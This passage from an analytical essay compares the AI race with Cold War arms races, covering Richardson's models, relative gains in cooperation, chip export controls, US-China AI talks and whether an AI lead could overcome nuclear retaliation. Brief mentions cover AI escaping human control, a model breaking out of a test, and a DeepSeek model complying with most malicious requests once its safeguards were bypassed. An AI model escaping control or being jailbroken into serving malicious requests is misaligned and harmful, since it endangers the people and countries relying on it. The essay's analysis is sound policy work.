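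Seeking a relative advantage need not produce an arms race either. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, describes a version in which a country reacts to the gap between the two sides, so that K(y − x) replaces ky. The notes show that this version always settles, because a country that has caught up has nothing left to react to. But if each country wants twice the other's arms, the term becomes K(2y − x), and with K at 0.5 the numbers are the same as in the runaway column. The outcome depends on how large a lead each side wants, as well as on whether the advantage is relative.

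Richardson tested his equations on the combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The amount above about £195 million roughly doubled every year, from £4 million to 10, 20, 44 and 94 million. The fit is very close, but it rests on only four yearly changes. It also gives only the difference between k, the strength of each side's reaction to the other's arms, and a, the restraint imposed by the burden of its own. Smith points out that arms industries growing by themselves, without any reaction between the alliances, could have produced the same curve. So could two alliances that were both reacting to a third country.

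Richardson described his arms race equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Later researchers, with much more data, found only limited evidence that rivals react to each other's military spending in a stable way. India and Pakistan looked like the best case from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries openly became nuclear powers. This would be expected if nuclear weapons made each side care less about the other's spending, but it is only one case. Smith also warns that such estimates change with the measure of spending and the form of the equation.

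### Contractors, laboratories and elections

Domestic explanations start with the people who build, buy and vote for weapons. James Kurth, an American political scientist, argued in the 1970s that the Pentagon tended to give a company a new contract as its last one ran out, to keep the production line open. He called this the "follow-on imperative". Lockheed, for instance, built the Polaris, Poseidon and Trident submarine missiles one after another. But the navy had to replace old missiles anyway, and an experienced builder was a sensible choice. Kurth's theory therefore explains who got the work and when better than it explains why the country wanted missiles.

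Graham Allison stressed bargaining within the government. Each armed service wants different weapons, and the resulting force may be one nobody would have chosen. Carl Kaysen's suspicion that McNamara asked for the fewest missiles the services would accept fits this account. Elections add pressure from outside the government. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that turned out not to exist.

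In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), Matthew Evangelista compared how the two superpowers developed new weapons. In the United States, scientists and officers usually promoted an idea from below and used the Soviet threat to win support for it. In the Soviet Union, leaders ordered new weapons from the top, often in response to an American one. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne recall in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021) that Herbert York, who had run an American weapons laboratory, similarly blamed "technological exuberance" for the arms race.

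A 1995 study for the Pentagon, which Trachtenberg and colleagues quote, found that the Soviet Union responded to advances in American technology, but that the number of weapons it built depended mainly on its defence industry's need for steady production. Both theories can therefore be true of the same arsenal, because a rival can influence which missiles a country designs while the country's own industry influences how many it makes.

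Trachtenberg and colleagues object mainly to the idea that American restraint would bring Soviet restraint. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, told Congress that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Trachtenberg and colleagues make a good case that Soviet restraint did not automatically follow American restraint, though they rely heavily on interviews with former officials, many of whom had worked on the policies in question. One of their examples also supports McNamara, because it describes Soviet planners reacting to American forces. Richard Perle, a Reagan administration official, argued that when the United States stopped at 1,000 Minuteman silos, it gave Soviet planners a fixed number of targets to build against.

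The Soviet Union also had rivals other than the United States to react to. *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (The Strategy Bridge, 2022) says that Soviet leaders with memories of the 1941 invasion worried first about a rearmed Germany, while Americans worried about a nuclear Pearl Harbor. From 1969 to the early 1980s, the Soviet army facing China grew from 15 divisions to more than 50. Soviet spending that did not follow American spending therefore did not necessarily have domestic causes.

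### Wohlstetter's check on American forecasts

Between 1962 and 1972, American defense secretaries usually underestimated future Soviet missile and bomber numbers in their long-range forecasts to Congress, although many critics of the arms race believed that the United States habitually exaggerated Soviet plans and then armed against the exaggeration. *Racing Forward? Or Ambling Back?* (Wohlstetter, 1976) compared 51 of these forecasts with the actual numbers. The low end of the forecast range was never too high, the middle was too high only twice, and the high end reached the actual number only nine times. American spending on strategic forces also fell, from $32.6 billion in fiscal year 1952 to $7.7 billion in 1976, in constant dollars.

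The CIA's own history, *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, confirms the underestimates. In October 1964, American intelligence analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. In their 1965 forecast, analysts explicitly assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only "a satisfactory deterrent".

A critic in The New York Review of Books replied to Wohlstetter that the Soviet threat had seldom turned out worse than the estimated worst case. This is wrong for the number of Soviet launchers in the 1960s, which exceeded the high end of the estimate in 42 of 51 forecasts. The forecasts are not independent, because the same officials made similar ones year after year, but they still count against the claim that officials regularly exaggerated the threat.

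Wohlstetter refuted less than he thought, because he counted launchers and bombers, and a country can underestimate how many missiles its rival has while overestimating what they can do. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) finds that the United States seriously overestimated the capabilities of Soviet intercontinental missiles in the 1970s, when many Americans feared for their Minuteman silos. Earlier underestimates of the Soviet buildup had added to that fear, because its size came as a shock. Forecasting errors in either direction can therefore contribute to an arms race.

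Lower budgets do not show that the United States had stopped competing, since it was buying more accurate missiles with several warheads each. Wohlstetter's forecasts do not show whether Soviet leaders were reacting to American weapons. The superpowers watched each other, but neither simply copied the other, and domestic interests strongly influenced what each bought.

### Who is paying for the AI race

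A race for relative military advantage should look different from one for profit or prestige.

| What to look at | If states want a military lead | If companies want profit or prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Governments, mainly through defence budgets | Companies, shareholders and lenders |
| What the builders promise | Military superiority | Customers, revenue and first place |
| How spending responds to a foreign rival's success | It rises | It follows demand and competitors at home |
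| Trade with the rival | The government blocks useful sales | Companies sell what they can |

Private money pays for nearly all of the AI race. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) lists whether capital markets can finance up to $9 trillion of investment over five years as one of the main limits on the race. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, told Rodriguez in October 2025 that AI made up roughly 1 percent of the American defence budget. That is $8 or 9 billion a year out of about $850 billion, or around a fiftieth of the $400 billion or more going into AI data centres. Scharre calls this a competition over which armed forces adopt AI best, and does not think it is an arms race.

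His figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because an army can rent a model that a company spent billions developing. A government could therefore care a great deal about its lead and pay very little for it. Spending on some military AI is also hard to separate from the budgets for aircraft, satellites and intelligence, and the estimate predates the Pentagon's "AI-First" strategy. Still, the contrast with warheads, which governments paid for, is striking.

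AI companies say different things to different audiences. According to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and planned to tell investors that its potential market exceeded $30 trillion. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". In Washington the industry talks more about China. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, argues that AI rules would help China gain superiority, and Ferguson reports that it raised more than $125 million in a year. Both messages are self-serving, so the sums involved are better evidence of the industry's motives than its statements are. American weapons scientists used the Soviet threat much as the AI industry uses China.

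The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 is a rare chance to see how American spending responds to a Chinese success. R1 came close to the best American models at what seemed a much lower cost. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about 17 percent of its market value in a day because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips. If they had believed they were watching an arms race, they would have expected the rival's success to increase spending. The large American companies later spent more, but Microsoft had announced its $80 billion plan for data centres before R1 appeared, and executives pointed to customer demand that they could not yet meet. This one episode cannot rule out some reaction to China. Chinese companies now release strong models so often that almost any increase in American spending comes soon after one.

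American trade policy gives mixed evidence on whether rivalry or domestic interests drive the AI race. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its second most powerful chip, the H200, to approved customers in China. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, explains in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the decision reflected a belief that such sales would earn money and spread American standards without endangering the American lead. A government chiefly afraid of losing a military advantage would hardly have taken that risk. But profit cannot explain why the administration kept the best chips off the Chinese market at Nvidia's expense.

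Rivalry with China has had a clearer effect on regulation. In May 2026 Trump postponed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new models, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. He added that the United States was "leading everybody", which sounds at least as much like pride as fear. In June he signed a weaker version of the order.

The companies also react to one another, so Richardson's equations may describe OpenAI and Anthropic better than the United States and China, if the fatigue term is changed. Richardson assumed that fatigue slows growth because weapons cost money and earn none, whereas a data centre can earn back its cost. If each round of spending brings in enough revenue to pay for a larger one, the fatigue coefficient a becomes negative and spending grows even without a rival. It is too early to tell whether AI companies have reached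 that point, because even Anthropic, which Karpf thinks is winning, has by his account had only two profitable quarters in a row.

### Whether the race has a finish line

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House presented AI as a single race between countries and compared it with the space race. It argued that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Much of the plan consists of help for private companies, such as fewer rules, faster permits for data centres and support for exports, so the government was relying on commercial motives to achieve the dominance it wanted.

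Kahl sees the AI competition as several contests rather than a single race. They are over the best models, computing power, the worldwide adoption of technology and standards, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. Leading in one does not automatically mean leading in the others. He expects American companies to keep their lead in the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper models and put AI into machines. He calls the likely result "asymmetric" bipolarity, with each country ahead in different fields.

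He is probably right about the next few years, since factories and armies change slowly. His argument would weaken if the best models became good enough to design robots and run factories with little help, since a lead in models could then quickly produce leads in the other contests. The race can also continue without a finish line, which Smith notes arms races never had. A country that leads in some fields and trails in others still has reason to compete, both to keep its leads and to catch up where it is behind.

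### How much the difference explains

If China gave up on AI, American companies would probably keep most of their spending plans, because they would still be competing with one another for customers and investors. The fact that military advantage is relative therefore explains only a small part of current spending on AI. It explains more of what governments do, including their export controls on chips, military adoption of AI and reluctance to regulate. These policies also affect companies, which would find it harder to race if Washington were less afraid of slowing them down.

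The superpowers also kept building nuclear weapons after they could retaliate, partly for domestic reasons. Knowing whether a capability has a sufficiency point therefore helps in judging whether governments could safely stop building, but it is a poor way to predict when they will.

A collapse in AI profits would be a much better test of what drives the AI race than anything that has happened so far. If investors withdrew and governments paid instead, as they always have for warheads, that would show that fear of a rival can sustain the race without commercial help. If spending fell and stayed low, that would show that the race had been mostly commercial.

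## Relative gains and cooperation on AI

A government that fears falling behind in AI may turn down a deal that would leave it better off, because the deal would help its rival more. International relations scholars call what one party gains from a deal, minus what the other gains, its relative gain. This differs from relative advantage, which concerns what a capability is worth rather than how a deal divides its benefits. A swap of wheat for oil can benefit one country more than the other although neither good is a weapon, and a battleship gave Britain a relative advantage over Germany whether or not the two were negotiating. The concepts are connected because a government that values AI mainly for the lead it gives over a rival will care a great deal about how much any deal helps that rival's AI.

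### A deal that one side refuses

Joseph Grieco, a political scientist at Duke University, made the standard case for worrying about relative gains in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). No world government protects states from one another, so each has to consider what its partner might later do with a larger share. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they care less about gaining as much as possible than about not losing ground. He expressed the value of a deal to a state as

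U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's, and k is how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, gives the example of a deal worth 25 units to one state and 60 to its partner, a gap of 35. Whether the first state accepts depends on k.

| k | Cost of the gap | Value of the deal (U) | Decision |
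|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 | 18 | Accept |
| 0.7 | 24.5 | 0.5 | Just accept |
| 1.0 | 35 | −10 | Refuse |

The state breaks even when k is about 0.71. If k is 1, the partner can make the deal acceptable by handing over four units. The gains become 29 and 56, the gap falls to 27, and the deal is worth 2 to the state. A transfer is effective because it raises V and narrows the gap. An equal split of a real benefit leaves no gap, so it is acceptable at any k. Relative gains therefore prevent a deal only when the partners cannot even out the benefits. This is a serious difficulty for AI, because China could pay more for American chips but could not hand back half of what its researchers learned by using them.

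Lieshout objects that Grieco ignores what would happen without a deal. A state that faces certain destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally benefits far more. Grieco's formula can account for this if V and W measure the improvement over having no deal, because V is then very large for the threatened state.

### More rivals, and the cost of using force

The political scientist Duncan Snidal accepted that relative gains can prevent cooperation between two states, but showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that they matter much less when there are more states. If the state in Lieshout's example has two equally worrying rivals and only one of them is party to the deal, its rivals gain 30 on average. That is 5 more than the state's own 25, so it refuses only if k is above 5. With three rivals, the average is 20, which is less than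 the state gains, so it accepts at any k. If it refused, it would fall behind states that make deals with one another.

Peter Liberman argued in *Trading with the Enemy* (1996) that when several powers can change allies, a state is unlikely to make itself safer by trading less, and that economic conflict can make a rival more threatening.

Neither argument helps much with AI, where two countries are far ahead of the rest. Snidal himself acknowledged that relative gains might still affect cooperation when a few states matter most.

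Robert Powell, of the University of California, Berkeley, showed in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that the same state could care about relative gains or mainly about its own, depending on its circumstances. Realists had tended to assume the first, and their liberal critics the second. A gap in gains is dangerous if a rival could later use it to attack and gain more than it lost in the war. If the rival would lose more than it gained, the state can take its 25 and let its partner have 60. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, concludes that the earlier debate had confused cause and effect, because how much a state worries about relative gains is something to be explained.

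On this view, k is the state's expected loss per unit of the gap. Suppose the state would lose two units for each unit of the gap if its rival exploited it, and the probability that the rival does so is q. Then k is 2q, and the state should accept Lieshout's deal if q is below about 36 percent.

Grieco was not satisfied with either reply. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, a 1993 exchange with Powell and Snidal, he complained that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of answering it. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it omitted other reasons to care about the gap. This objection is reasonable, since a government might fear losing bargaining power in later trade talks even if nobody expected a war. But Powell's account is more useful here because it lets us ask how nuclear weapons and AI should affect k.

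### What nuclear weapons and AI do to k

Mutual vulnerability should lower k, because neither country can then turn extra wealth or better technology into conquest. *The Nuclear Bubble*, the Alexander Hamilton Society's review of Lieber and Press's book, notes that by this logic nuclear deterrence should have made arms races and worries about relative wealth obsolete, yet both persisted. For example, Western governments jointly restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc until 1994 through a committee called CoCom. They had some reason to, because better electronics could help the Soviet Union fight a conventional war or hide its submarines. Nuclear weapons probably lower k between the United States and China too, but not to zero while the two might fight over Taiwan.

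A cumulative technology should raise k, but only if the partner's gain compounds faster than the state's own. Suppose a country sells chips to its rival, and the seller gains 25 while the rival gains 60. With k at 0.2, the sale is worth 18 to the seller. If the rival's researchers then use the chips to triple their gain to 180 while the seller's profit stays at 25, the gap grows to 155 and the value of the sale falls to −6, as if k had been about 0.9 from the start. If the seller also tripled its profit by investing it, the sale would be worth 54.

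### Chip export controls

American controls on chip exports are the clearest relative-gains policy in AI. Nvidia and its Chinese customers would both gain from a sale, but Washington has blocked such sales because of what China could do with the chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the policy to October 2022, when the United States imposed sweeping controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration later extended them to more products and many more Chinese companies. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Eight months later Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200, so a single administration can change its view of how much the American lead over China matters.

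These controls harm both sides. The Cairo Review puts the disruption to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars, and China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals. The economists Damien Besancenot and Radu Vranceanu still think breaking economic ties can be rational. ESSEC Business School's *Economic Decoupling and National Interest* describes their model, in which a country breaks ties much as an established company accepts losses to keep a competitor out of its market.

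Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues for tighter controls to secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It argues that an advantage in computing power will compound into better algorithms and then into a lasting lead. If that is right, the chips are worth much more to China than their price. The paper cites one analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

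The American lead has so far been a matter of months. Anthropic blames the small lead partly on distillation and partly on ways around the export controls. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train models on American chips in South-East Asia, because the law restricts chip sales but not remote access. These routes could explain why a large advantage in computing power has produced such a small lead. A lead of two years therefore looks optimistic, because the government would have to close them all at once. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic competes with the companies that the controls would weaken.

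Anthropic also argues that a large lead would make AI safer, because in a close race companies would skip safety tests and governments would hesitate to regulate. This is plausible, since a company two years ahead can spend three months on testing much more easily than one three months ahead.

The paper's further claim, that talks with China go best when the United States has a large advantage, is weaker. The paper says this lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI, trade and strategic competition. A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to think the United States would use any lead against China. By Powell's reasoning, this should make China more sensitive to relative gains and less willing to sign any agreement that preserved the American lead. Moscow may have rejected the Baruch Plan for the same reason.

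The Cairo Review argues nearly the opposite, that the controls prevent any international safety regime because such a regime would need China. Its 2025 prediction that they would continue to block progress was too strong, since the American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents while American restrictions were still in force.

### Sharing safety techniques and slowing down together

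Safety techniques are easier to share than chips. Suppose an American laboratory finds a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its users, and offers it to Chinese companies. Both countries become less likely to suffer from an accident with a Chinese model, a benefit of, say, 20 units each. If the method also makes Chinese models more useful, adding 5 to China's gain, the offer is worth 20 − 5k to the United States, which is positive if k is below 4. But some safety research makes models much more useful. Training models on human ratings of their answers helped make them both better behaved and commercially successful.

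*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that shared risks make cooperation rational even for a country that expects to win a race. It lists five kinds of catastrophe, including AI that escapes human control, misuse of AI that obeys its owners, and a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first. Technical work on making AI do what its designers intend would remove only the first of these. Racing also leaves less time for that work. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

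Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the shared risks, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because they doubt that it would bring a decisive advantage. With these payoffs, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival doesn't.

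However, if the rival races, a state gets 1 by racing and 0 by not racing, so on these payoffs it never does worse by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that no rival is certain to race, and that a state makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. Putting their payoffs into Grieco's formula reveals another problem.

| Payoff to one state | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
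|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| k = 0.5 | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma returns for any k above zero, because even a slight preference for being ahead breaks the tie between racing alone and mutual restraint. Their argument works only if racing alone is clearly worse for the racer than mutual restraint. If the risk of catastrophe to the racer cut its payoff from 3 to 2, it would prefer mutual restraint as long as k was below 0.5. Such a cut is quite possible, since an AI that escaped human control would also endanger the country that built it. But governments would have to believe this, and many do not yet seem to.

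A joint slowdown is the hardest kind of cooperation to judge, partly because each side can sincerely believe that the other gains more from it. Suppose American AI is twice as capable as Chinese AI and both double in capability every year, so China is 12 months behind. If the two countries agree to slow growth to about 1.4-fold a year, the ratio stays the same but China is now 24 months behind. Beijing could complain that the agreement had doubled the American lead, while Washington could complain that China would use the extra time to copy American methods.

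Each side would also worry that the other would cheat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore want ways to verify compliance and penalties that outweigh the gains from cheating. They acknowledge that few concrete proposals for enforcement exist, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

### Accidents, terrorism and the talks of 2026

Countries should be able to cooperate against accidents and terrorism even if they worry about relative gains, because both avoid similar harm and neither gains much it could use against the other. If each gains 20, the gap is zero, so k, the weight a country gives to relative gains, makes no difference. A government would also gain little by cheating. If it failed to warn its rival about a runaway AI agent, the agent could spread back over the same networks.

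But some measures against misuse would hurt one country more than the other. In a test that Anthropic cites, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common way around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so Washington might want both countries to keep their most dangerous models closed. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China is using open models to court other countries, so China would lose more from such a rule. It would be much easier for the two countries to exchange warnings about terrorist plots.

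In 2026 the Chinese and US governments kept to the easier subjects in their talks on AI. They had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in September 2026 they held the first dialogue on it within their regular trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Combining AI with trade could make it easier to compensate whichever side gained less, perhaps with lower tariffs, but a trade dispute could also interrupt the AI talks. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, reports that when President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, he proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

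The theory predicts this, since the published commitments cover risks to both countries and do not limit their AI capabilities. But this is only weak evidence, because the promises require very little of either country and leaders like having something to announce. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

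Even a channel for reporting AI incidents can raise worries about relative gains. A warning that a model has broken out of a test could tell a rival what the model can do and how well its developer guards it. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wants the United States and China to be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that officials have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If the threshold for an alert is too low, companies will resist giving away secrets, and if it is too high, the warnings may come too late.

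On 24 November 2026, with the next round of US-China AI talks still scheduled for that month, Caixin published Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, which proposed a more ambitious subject for the talks, what developers must do before they release a system. Following such rules would delay releases, so each government would want proof that the other's companies were being delayed just as long.

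## Whether an AI lead could overcome nuclear retaliation

Relative gains in AI would matter most if a country could turn them into a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to disarm or coerce every rival without suffering unacceptable losses. Against a nuclear-armed rival, the country would need a way to prevent or block retaliation.

The United States and China can both have enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack, but only one of them can have a decisive advantage in AI, meaning enough to defeat the other. That advantage would last only while its holder stopped its rivals from recovering. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who hopes that AI could bring an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

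The argument that an AI lead could bring this about has four premises.

1. The leader's head start becomes a large gap in capability.
2. The gap gives the leader the means to disarm its nuclear rivals or block their retaliation.
3. The leader acquires these means before its rivals can react.
4. The leader keeps control of its AI throughout.

If each of the four premises has an even chance of being true, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four are true is 1 in 16. Current AI leads are a few months long, and it is uncertain whether they will grow. But even a very large lead would not be decisive if the rival could still destroy the leader's cities, so most of the dispute is about the means of disarming the rival.

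### What AI would have to make cheaper

In a June 2026 assessment for AI Frontiers, Govind Pimpale makes a detailed case that AI could make a disarming strike possible. An attacker would have to destroy the victim's weapons, prevent a launch on warning, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that cost, more than physics, has kept this out of reach, and that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s.

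His evidence on costs comes partly from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration 21 or 22 percent, and production 31 to 51 percent. If AI did all the research and administration at no cost, total costs would fall by only a half to two-thirds. For a tenfold reduction, production would also have to become about 70 to 80 percent cheaper.

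Pimpale expects savings in production. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But production also includes materials, welding and launch operations, and better design can only partly reduce their costs. A threefold saving is easier to believe than a tenfold one, and by his figures it would still leave an interceptor costing more than three times as much as the missile it was meant to stop.

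### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Pimpale proposes finding submarines by satellite and following them with underwater drones. In some conditions, radar satellites can detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites with lasers could find stationary submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, though that depth looks optimistic, since the laser systems that map the seabed from aircraft reach only several tens of metres even in clear water. The drones matter most, because a submarine moving at 10 knots can be 18 kilometres away an hour after a satellite has spotted it.

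Rodriguez interviewed Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani in November 2025. Winter-Levy thinks AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors. But he stresses that the search is difficult because it covers tens of millions of square miles and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater. Seawater also blocks nearly all electromagnetic radiation. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and shipping is making the ocean noisier.

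The hunted navy would also respond, perhaps by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Iskander Rehman suggests in a Modern War Institute article that autonomous underwater vehicles could imitate the signature of a missile submarine, so AI would help the hider as well. A footnote by James Fearon in Kreps and colleagues' volume relays the idea that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy could hunt them. Lake Qinghai is only about 30 metres deep, so the Chinese version looks doubtful. An attacker that missed one submarine could face as many as 200 warheads.

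Mobile launchers are more exposed. Winter-Levy considers AI proven at searching satellite images for them. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives foreign agencies pictures for training their software. Lalwani notes that crews have traditionally moved launchers at night or under cloud, but the radar satellites Pimpale describes would work in both conditions.

Even so, a launcher can move after a satellite has seen it. At 60 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after 10 minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres if the ground is open. If it drives twice as fast, the area is four times as large. Winter-Levy therefore mentions faster driving as a countermeasure that a country without advanced AI could adopt. Continuous tracking would defeat this countermeasure, but only if the satellites survived and never lost the launcher in a tunnel or under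 netting.

Decoys make it harder for an attacker to find every launcher. Suppose a country has 100 real launchers and 900 decoys, and the attacker's software recognises 95 percent of the real ones but mistakes 5 percent of the decoys for launchers. It would flag 95 launchers and 45 decoys. The attacker could spare warheads for the decoys, but would not know where the other five launchers were. If the attacker made the software less selective to catch them, it would have to attack many more decoys.

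### Missile defence and other ways to deliver a bomb

An attacker with good missile defences would not have to destroy all of its victim's nuclear weapons in a first strike. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, like Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan from the 1980s that proved too expensive. The victim could respond by building more missiles, unless a large AI lead had made interceptors cheaper than missiles.

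Fearon replies that a country facing such a defence has better options than building more of the same missiles. It could use hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre in flight, or put warheads briefly into orbit so the defender could not predict where they would come down. It could also avoid missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, apparently in part because of American missile defence. Governments fail to keep out large quantities of drugs, so Fearon doubts they could reliably keep out small nuclear devices. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack its airfields.

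These alternatives seriously weaken the argument from missile defence, because Pimpale's cost comparison covers only interceptors and missiles. But some would be alarming. A government that hid nuclear devices in a rival's cities would have to trust the people guarding them, and if the rival found one, it might treat that as the start of a war. Fearon accepts that restoring deterrence could be expensive and dangerous.

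### Disabling command systems

The attacker might instead stop the order to retaliate from getting through. Lalwani and Winter-Levy regard a cyberattack on command networks as perhaps the most plausible way to do this, since the networks are much easier to reach than a command bunker 700 metres underground. AI is also already good at finding software flaws. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that autonomous weapons could attack command centres unusually fast.

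Fearon would disconnect nuclear systems from outside networks much more rigorously and protect radio messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. The disruption from an attack on communications would also be temporary. The attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before engineers restored the links, so hacking could help a disarming strike but not replace one.

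Pimpale agrees that an attacker is unlikely to take over an early-warning system completely. He thinks AI might find flaws that let the attacker confuse or delay the system, which could be enough if the warheads arrived quickly. He notes that a missile fired from a submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes.

The victim can prepare for the loss of its leaders by giving others, or a machine, the authority to launch. Rehman reports that Russia apparently still has Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system that passes launch authority down if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system. Such arrangements make an attack on the leadership much less attractive, but they raise the risk of accidental nuclear war.

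### A strike that nobody can test

The attacker's greatest difficulty is that it has to do all of this at once, without ever having practised on the real target, whereas air traffic controllers learn from millions of flights. Fearon argues that even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success when thousands of uncertain steps have to go right. He cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who goes further, arguing that combining the sensor data may be impossible for any computer.

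Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had correctly identified every decoy, and then launch hundreds or thousands of warheads on that basis. If the strike destroyed 95 percent of China's roughly 620 warheads, about 31 would survive.

Pimpale thinks leaders would be less reluctant to strike if more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. He estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. But that estimate assumes the strike works as planned, and a leader would also have to consider the damage any surviving warheads would do in retaliation.

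Pimpale concludes that a superpower with a large enough lead in AI might achieve nuclear primacy, the ability to strike first without suffering retaliation. Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect that near-certainty of preventing retaliation will remain extremely hard to achieve, so nuclear deterrence would still limit what the leading state could impose. Rehman expects AI to accelerate and distort the contest between hiding nuclear forces and finding them without ending it, with each side ahead at different times.

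The sceptics have the better case, because the victim can still retaliate if the attacker leaves even one problem unsolved. Pimpale's strongest point is that governments that merely believe their deterrent is weakening might build more warheads, rely more on launching at the first warning or attack each other's satellites. Fearon similarly thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

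### Speed and control

Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states adapt. A country that could hide its nuclear weapons if it had ten years might still be in danger if it had only one year. New submarines take a long time to build. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025).

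However, the attacker needs hardware too. A rival would see thousands of new satellites and interceptors being deployed, and could start to respond years before they were ready. Winter-Levy is more concerned about software that gets more out of intelligence a state already collects, because a rival might not notice the improvement. This makes a sudden window of vulnerability more likely for mobile launchers, which existing satellites photograph, than for submarines, which an attacker could find only with a new network of sensors in the sea. A country that did notice could use decoys or raise its alert level much sooner than it could build a submarine.

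The faster AI improves, the harder it may be to control. Katzke and Futerman argue that only a very rapid jump would bring a decisive advantage, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. But a rapid jump would leave little time to develop new methods of control, and a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it. Faster progress therefore makes the third premise more likely to be true, but it also makes the fourth less likely.

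### Models of the race

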